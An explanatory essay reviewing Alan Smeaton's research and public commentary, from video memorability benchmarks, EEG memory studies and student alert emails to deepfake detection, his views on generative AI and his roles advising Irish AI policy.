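A lifelog can remind its owner of something they have forgotten. Smeaton later studied why people remember some things and not others, using short videos that many people could watch under the same conditions. Much of this work was for a shared test called Predicting Media Memorability, which began in 2018 as part of the MediaEval benchmarking campaign. Smeaton was among its organisers by 2020.

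*Experiences from the MediaEval Predicting Media Memorability Task* (Seco de Herrera, Constantin and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Volunteers watch a stream of clips and press the space bar whenever they see one for the second time. To test long-term memory, they return after 24 to 72 hours and watch a new sequence. A clip's basic score is the share of viewers who recognise it, so if 30 out of 38 do, it scores 0.79. In most years the organisers also adjusted short-term scores for how long ago viewers had first seen the clip. Research teams then train models to predict clip scores they have not been given.

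The organisers used three collections, with very different numbers of viewers:

| Collection | Clips | Average viewers per clip, short term | Average viewers per clip, long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMem | 10,000, silent, 7 seconds | 38 | 13 |
| TRECVid 2019 captioning videos | Up to 2,204 used, with sound | 22 | 7 |
| Memento10k | 10,000, 3 seconds | 90 | None |

A score from a few people is mostly luck. Some of the TRECVid clips had only three long-term viewers, so their basic scores could take only four values. Even in VideoMem, the consistency of viewers' responses was 0.616 for short-term memory but only 0.364 for long-term memory, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low consistency limits how well a model can be expected to predict the rankings.

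Predictions were much worse for long-term memory. This may be partly because there were too few viewers, but attempts to work out long-term scores from short-term ones were also inconclusive, and the organisers concluded that different qualities make a clip memorable in the short and long term. In 2022 they dropped the long-term task and replaced the TRECVid videos. *Overview of The MediaEval 2022 Predicting Video Memorability Task* (Sweeney, Constantin and colleagues, 2022) gives data quality as the reason for replacing the videos. The new test was more reliable, but it measured memory over minutes, which is different from the everyday forgetting that had interested Smeaton.

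### Looking for memory in brain signals

The task also included experiments with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Overview of the EEG Pilot Subtask at MediaEval 2021* (2022) describes the first, in which 11 people watched 450 videos in blocks of 50 and said after each video whether it was a repeat. They remembered nearly all the repeats, and some missed none, so there were too few forgotten videos to train a model on.

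Sweeney, Healy and Smeaton (2023) used a harder test in *Memories in the Making*. Twelve people wore electrodes while watching 1,000 three-second clips. One to three days later they saw the same clips mixed with 1,000 new ones and pressed a key for the ones they recognised. The researchers turned the brain signals from the first viewing into images and trained an image-recognition network on them to predict which clips each person would remember.

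They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a remembered clip above a forgotten one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best models averaged 0.567, using slow brain waves from a single electrode over the right temporal lobe, a region earlier research had linked to forming memories. Models that used all 28 electrodes and models that used a different single electrode both averaged slightly below 0.5.

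An AUC of 0.567 is far too low to be useful for predicting what someone will remember. It may still reflect a real effect, because results from the right temporal electrode were better than chance for 11 of the 12 people. The other person answered "not seen" for more than 90% of clips, at a suspiciously regular pace. Sweeney and colleagues also saw support for a distinct "moment of memorability", when the brain marks an experience for keeping, but their evidence doesn't show this because they compared electrodes rather than moments in time, and each image covered the whole clip.

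They also found that the remembered clips had significantly higher published memorability scores for only two of the 12 people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that some clips are memorable to nearly everyone, since the scores should then help to predict what each person remembers. But the scores measured short-term memory and the experiment tested memory after a day or more, so this may be the same gap between the two that the MediaEval organisers had found.

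### Alerting first-year students

Smeaton's work on student data used logs from Moodle, DCU's online learning system, which records every page a student opens, so students did not need to wear a device. The project first aimed to predict who would drop out, and *Predicting “At Risk” Students from log data*, by Smeaton, Smyth and colleagues, lists age, gender, marital status and socio-economic status among the data they had been given. The later system, PredictED, made its predictions from Moodle activity alone and sent them to the students. *Student Data*, by Corrigan, Glynn and colleagues, describes this as putting knowledge "back in the students' hands". Smeaton later wanted much the same for personal data in general.

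*Using Educational Analytics to Improve Test Performance*, by Corrigan, Smeaton and colleagues, describes how the program worked in ten first-semester modules. Each week, the program used four facts about a student: how many pages they had opened, the average time they opened them, the balance between weekend and weekday use, and the balance between on-campus and off-campus use. It had learned from earlier years' logs and exam results which patterns tended to go with passing or failing. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 12 weeks, so that each used only the information available by that week.

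The predictions were better than chance but not very accurate. After the first three or four weeks, predictions for the best modules typically had an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. Students then received a weekly email. In some modules it told them, in effect, whether they were doing well or needed to work harder, and in others where they stood in the class. The emails also included contact details for the lecturer and student support.

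Students opted in for 1,181 of the 1,558 eligible registrations. Participants averaged 61.25 per cent in their exams, compared with 58.58 per cent for those who stayed out. Participants did better in eight of the ten modules, and the difference was significant in three. The largest gap was in mathematics for economics and business, where participants averaged 69.4 per cent and the others 60.8.

Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the emails had improved students' marks. But the students had chosen whether to receive them, and those who signed up for weekly advice on their studies may well have worked harder anyway. The two groups had entered DCU with similar school results, including in mathematics, which makes a difference in ability less likely. It doesn't rule out a difference in motivation, as the researchers acknowledged. The students who received the emails did get higher marks,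 but it is unknown how much of the difference the emails caused.

The researchers could have asked for consent and still run a fair test by inviting everyone to join and then choosing at random which volunteers got the emails that semester. Azcona, Corrigan and colleagues later reported on two years of the alerts and concluded that the alerts improved performance and so helped to keep students at the university. For the first year's exam results, they too compared students who had opted in with those who had not.

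## Public statements on generative AI and advice to the Irish government

In 2019 Smeaton gave his master's students at DCU an assignment to make deepfakes, videos in which AI puts one person's face on another person's body. He told The Irish Times that November, in the interview *Be afraid*, that understanding how people make the fakes is a step towards detecting them. The students shot two 30-second videos on their phones. A basic fake then took a couple of hours of programming and almost a day of computing.

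Smeaton described the method for making fake videos as "a cold war of sorts" between two algorithms. One replaces the face in every frame, and the other assesses whether the result looks real. Each improves in response to the other until neither can improve further. A good fake needs hundreds or thousands of pictures of the face, which is why celebrities were the first targets.

Smeaton was calmer than the newspaper, which wrote of an "information apocalypse". He pointed out that a film director could use the same technique to see how an actor would look in a role. By 2021 he and two of his students were warning that deepfakes could spread fake news and persuade people that events had happened when they had not.

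### Looking for a pulse in deepfakes

Smeaton's group hoped to detect deepfakes by their lack of a heartbeat. Skin changes colour very slightly with each beat, too little for the eye to see, and a technique called Euler video magnification makes the change visible:

1. The program splits each frame into layers, from coarse to fine detail.
2. In each layer it picks out changes that repeat at a chosen rate. For a pulse of 60 to 180 beats a minute, that is one to three times a second.
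3. It multiplies those changes, for instance by 50, and adds them back to the video.

In 2019 Smeaton told The Irish Times that these colour changes "are not present in deepfakes". But in *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification*, Das, Negi and Smeaton (2021) concluded that deepfake software preserves the colour changes in the original footage. They used 400 sets of videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 contest, and 30 sets they assembled themselves. In their example, a real video and its deepfake both showed a pulse of 65.78 beats a minute.

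They also tested whether magnification would expose other flaws, such as frames that don't quite match their neighbours. It made every detector they tried less accurate:

| Detector | Accuracy on original videos | Accuracy on magnified videos |
|---|---|---|
| Frame similarity, logistic regression | 68.7% | 53.7% |
| Frame similarity, decision tree | 65% | 62% |
| Frame similarity, neural network | 77% | 70% |
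| Frame similarity, neural network that tracks changes over time | 77% | 62% |
| Neural network trained on the frames themselves | 77.24% | 61.79% |

Accuracy fell further with stronger magnification, from 70.24 per cent when the program multiplied the changes by 10 to 60.49 per cent when it multiplied them by 50, probably because the program also magnified noise.

Even the better figures are unimpressive. About 81 per cent of the group's videos were fake, so unless the team balanced the test set, a program that labelled every video fake would have scored higher than all of these detectors. Das and colleagues noted that magnification caught some fakes that the other methods missed and so might be useful alongside them, but they gave no figures for this.

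Smeaton looked back on this work in *Facing up to the challenges of identifying deepfakes and essay cheats*, a 2025 Irish Times article in an advertiser-supported special report. According to the newspaper, his group used magnification to reach about 70 per cent in the challenge, and the other teams did about as well. This account makes magnification look more effective than the 2021 results did, since the group's detectors had reached 77 per cent without it. The contest's best entry, which combined several methods, scored 82.56 per cent.

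In the same interview he said that Meta, Google and Microsoft could probably solve the problem but had no motive to. He expected a public backlash to change their minds, after which detection would be "close to 100 per cent accurate". But Facebook and Microsoft had helped to run the 2020 contest, which offered a million dollars in prizes, so they had at least some interest in the problem. Smeaton's own description of the two competing algorithms also gives reason to doubt the forecast, because anyone with a better detector can use it to train a better faker.

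### What counts as AI

Smeaton has complained for years that companies use the term "AI" too loosely. In a 2021 essay for the Royal Irish Academy, he gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the firm notorious for targeting Facebook advertising in the 2016 US presidential election. He wrote, without giving a source, that its supposedly AI-based system was really a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, done in Microsoft Excel. He feared that such branding would "come back to haunt us", because people would expect intelligence and get simple processing.

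Smeaton had made a much broader complaint earlier, in DCU Invent's *Artificial intelligence is dead* (2016), an opinion piece he wrote for The Irish Times. He argued that machine translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars were all data analytics rather than AI. Researchers had once assumed that such tasks would require a computer to represent meaning and reason about it, but fast computers had done just as well by looking for patterns in huge amounts of data. He conceded that the results were the same, so perhaps this was the age of AI after all.

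Two years later he used the same distinction to argue that AI would not take over the world. In RTÉ's *Why AI will not outsmart us* (2018), he accepted that a program could in theory keep improving itself until it far exceeded human intelligence, and he mentioned Stephen Hawking's fear that this could end the human race. But he thought existing methods could not produce such a program, because they only found patterns of association and would not understand causes as people do, however much data they had. Taking over the world would also be a general task, and AI could do only limited ones, "so we're safe - for now".

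The second half of this argument now looks wrong, because one language model can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. The first half was about "current methodologies", so it offered little reassurance about later ones. Smeaton also made an odd exception for IBM's question-answering system Watson, which he said was not based on pattern matching, although in 2016 he had cited it as an example of data analytics passing for AI.

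### Generative AI and jobs

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Smeaton became a regular guest on Irish radio to explain it. In September 2023, in RTÉ's *What jobs won't disappear due to AI?*, he contrasted generative AI with older AI that had worked unseen for decades in shopping recommendations and medical diagnosis. He said generative AI was "in our faces" and thought people's fears about their jobs were a natural reaction.

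Smeaton argued that people make decisions using their memories, experience and emotions, while AI can supply only knowledge. He therefore saw AI as "a convenient assistant" that "cannot replace human decision-making". His example was Midjourney, which generates pictures but needs somebody with experience and taste to direct it. He considered jobs safe if they required creativity or judgement, and said that new technology had "almost always" created more jobs than it destroyed. He advised workers to keep learning.

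The claim about assistants looks much weaker at the end of 2026. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that can complete about two in five projects to a professional standard is more than an assistant for that kind of work.

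It still fails on most of them, and somebody has to decide which results to accept. The index also doesn't measure employment, so it can't be used to test Smeaton's forecast that jobs will change more than they disappear. That forecast rests on earlier technologies, none of which could do such a wide range of office work. By November 2024 his wording was more cautious: "some form of job transformation is likely".

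### Language models and the first brain recordings

In May 2024, Smeaton explained language models to general readers in the RTÉ article *What are Large Language Models and why is there so much chatter*. He compared training to arranging a bag of coloured balls on a flat surface so that similar colours lie close together. A model does this with words, so that "king" is close to "queen" and "queen" is far from "keyboard". He calculated that the text used to train GPT-4, printed as books, would fill a shelf 650 km long, which is longer than Ireland.

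Smeaton disliked companies' boasts about the size of their models, which reminded him of search engines that once competed over how many pages they had indexed. To show that size was not everything, he wrote that small models from the French company Mistral outperformed GPT-4 at logic and reasoning. In a paper four months later, he made the much weaker claim that a Mistral model had beaten an early Meta model five times its size on some tests.

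He also wrote that he was worried that big technology companies were concentrating on deploying AI and not on understanding it, because there was so much money to be made. He said he was not worried about AI taking over the world. But the two issues are connected, because if nobody knows how a model reasons, as he said in the same article, it is hard to be confident about what a more capable one would do.

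*Understanding Foundation Models* (Smeaton, September 2024) is about this lack of understanding. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people can adapt to many uses. Smeaton began with a puzzle in "leet speak", which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. GPT-3 could decode a famous leet-speak quotation that appears on the web many thousands of times. It could not decode "7H15 15 7H3 B357 P4P32 3V32" ("This is the best paper ever") unless it was first shown the quotation. GPT-4 and Claude 3 could decode the sentence without being shown the quotation first.

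Smeaton argued that better training rather than greater size explained this kind of progress. He cited small models that had almost caught up with the image-reading version of GPT-4 on a set of benchmarks. He also cited "grokking", in which a model that seems to have only memorised its training data suddenly becomes nearly perfect at a task after much more training. The small models are good evidence that size isn't the only thing that matters, but it could still matter a lot. The paper also has no direct evidence that grokking caused the improvements.

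The paper's subtitle is "Are We Back in 1924?" In July 1924 Hans Berger began the first EEG recordings of the human brain, using a technique that Smeaton's group later used in its memory experiments. Neuroscientists have worked in much the same way ever since. They give a person a task, see which parts of the brain become active, and infer what those parts do.

Researchers who study the inside of AI models similarly feed a model different inputs, record which of its artificial neurons become active, and look for the features those neurons represent. Smeaton discussed work from 2024 in which Anthropic's researchers found combinations of neurons in its model Claude that each had a single meaning. He regarded this as a first step comparable to Berger's. He expected the study of AI models to have "a very long way to go" too, because a century of brain research has not led to cures for Parkinson's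 disease or dementia.

He then cautioned against taking the comparison too far. The brain has up to 100 trillion connections, and by his estimate the largest language model had 0.3 per cent as many. The brain's connections are also chemically complex and change constantly, while a model's are simple numbers that change only during training. He concluded that neuroscience probably could not offer much guidance.

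The comparison describes the method better than it forecasts progress. Berger had to record through the skull, where the signals of millions of cells blur together. Researchers with access to a model can read every number in it, change one, and run the same input again. They could therefore progress much faster than neuroscientists did, though a model may still be too large and complex for them to understand.

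The paper also discusses benchmarks, a subject Smeaton knew well from TRECVid. He noted that companies could get high scores if the test questions had ended up in the training data. Open-ended answers were also a problem because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The website Chatbot Arena avoids this by having users choose between two models' answers, but he thought it measured popularity rather than quality.

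That same year he gave a talk titled *The LLM Wrecking Ball* at a multimedia conference. In the subtitle he asked whether his field was about to lose decades of work to models that handle pictures and video as well as text. TRECVid's 2025 search task suggests a partial answer, since most systems used such a model only for the final check.

### Deliberately biased models

In Smeaton's other language model study of 2024, *Capturing Bias Diversity in LLMs*, Gosavi, Kulkarni and Smeaton made eight biased versions of GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning each on conversations slanted towards one group: the young, the old, men, women, or one of four racial categories. They wanted to eventually merge the eight versions' answers into one that reflected a wider range of views.

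Volunteers typed questions, and the program answered each one using two of the biased models. The volunteers rated both answers from 1 (not biased) to 10 (completely biased). Across 156 responses, average ratings ranged from 5.14 for the model biased towards Asian people to 6.07 for the one biased towards "Australoid" people, an outdated racial term.

The volunteers evidently noticed some bias, but the study can't show how much of it came from the fine-tuning, because they did not rate the ordinary GPT-3.5 for comparison and the program also told each model to give a biased answer. Gosavi and colleagues concluded that their models gave "more nuanced and representative responses" than the original. They did not test this, and it seems unlikely, because they had told the "young" model to use slang and the "female" one to criticise men, which is closer to caricature than to a real range of opinion.

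### AI in the classroom

In Insight Centre's *Insight Education* (2024), Smeaton argued that universities could not enforce a ban on students' use of AI because they could not detect AI-written text. OpenAI had abandoned its own detector, which identified only 26 per cent of such text. In 2025 he told *The Irish Times* that vendors claimed their detectors were 98 or 99 per cent accurate, but that independent tests found accuracy in the 70s, which he called "simply unacceptable".

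He proposed building AI into courses instead. When 142 DCU undergraduates had access to an AI system in a data analytics module, they asked it for summaries, recaps of lectures they had missed, and explanations in their first languages. He wanted the state to consider paying for a shared national system, similar to one at the University of Michigan that keeps students' data away from the big technology companies.

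He also changed how he assessed students, asking a class of 200 for five-minute video presentations instead of essays. He said of this format, "you can't fake that", which is surprising because he had set deepfakes as coursework in 2019. Students can also use AI to write the script and slides, though Smeaton did check a sample of the videos for AI use.

### The AI Advisory Council

By then Smeaton was also advising the government on such questions as a member of the AI Advisory Council. The council first met in January 2024, and three of its members, Smeaton, Barry O'Sullivan and Susan Leavy, were from Insight, according to Insight Centre's *Profs O'Sullivan, Leavy and Smeaton appointed to AI Advisory Council* (2024). Members represent only themselves, as eolas Magazine's *New AI Advisory Council convenes* explains. The council advises the government on request and on other subjects it chooses,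 and helps explain AI to the public. After changes in November 2024 it had 15 members, including employees of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

In February 2025 the AI Advisory Council published recommendations on six subjects:

- **Work:** an "AI Observatory" to publish current data on jobs, skills and investment.
- **Business:** a national AI office, support for new companies, and a "sandbox" where firms can test products under a regulator's supervision.
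- **Education:** national guidelines, training for teachers, and free, private AI tools for all teachers and students.
- **Infrastructure:** an "AI Energy Council" to speed up the supply of clean power, and wider access to public data.
- **Facial recognition:** a clear legal basis before the police use it, independent tests in Irish conditions, and regular audits.
- **The arts:** a review of copyright law, and consideration of a law against making deepfakes of people without their consent.

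The education proposals are close to what Smeaton had argued for three months earlier, and he had worked on deepfakes for years. But the council issued its advice collectively, without naming who wrote each part, so his contribution is unknown. The council was more cautious about jobs than he had been in 2023. It was confident that work would change, but said nobody yet knew how AI would affect the total demand for labour.

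### Evidence to parliament

On 10 June 2025 Smeaton and Leavy appeared at the first meeting of the Irish parliament's committee on AI. Gript reported that Smeaton urged the committee to find the "sweet spot" between innovation and regulation. He said Europeans accept or even want more control over "many aspects of our society" than people elsewhere do, and he advised Ireland to stay close to the EU on regulation.

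He had already welcomed the EU's AI Act in his May 2024 article, though he made it sound stricter than it is. He wrote that companies would have to provide an inventory of their training data and could use only content they owned or had legal access to. For general-purpose models, the Act requires a public summary of the training content and a policy for complying with copyright law.

The committee's chairman, Malcolm Byrne, asked how European values could be applied globally. Leavy did not think they could be, and said Europe should lead by example. Smeaton was more hopeful because of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Foreign companies had to obey it to sell in Europe, and he said many had adopted its standards everywhere to avoid running two versions of a product. He expected the same of the AI Act: "Who wants to have ChatGPT Europe and ChatGPT for the rest of the world?"

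His argument depends on a second version being expensive. Training a second model often is, and companies usually use the same model in every country. The argument applies less to features, which a company can switch off in one region, or to launch dates. Google, for example, released its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but held it back from the EU until July because of questions about the GDPR.

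Companies' response to the AI Act has also been mixed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Signing commits a company only to a way of meeting European law, and doesn't show that it will apply the same standards elsewhere. The standards themselves were also in doubt after the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

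Smeaton and Leavy may both be partly right, because they were answering slightly different questions. A company can build one product that satisfies European regulators without sharing European values, and Europe's bans on particular uses of AI do not prevent those uses elsewhere.

### From adviser to the board of the AI Office

Smeaton is no longer on the advisory council, whose initial term was two years. The Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (August 2026) describes him as a former council member and an emeritus professor. It also names him as one of seven members of the first board of the AI Office of Ireland, along with Deirdre Ahern, a law professor who served on the council with him.

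The office is the kind of central body the council recommended in 2025. It coordinates the Irish regulators that enforce the EU AI Act, gives them access to technical experts, and promotes the use of AI in Ireland. It therefore has to pursue both aims that Smeaton had asked parliament to balance. The board oversees the office's work, giving him a formal responsibility he did not have as an adviser. Members serve for five years, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*, so his term should run until 2031.
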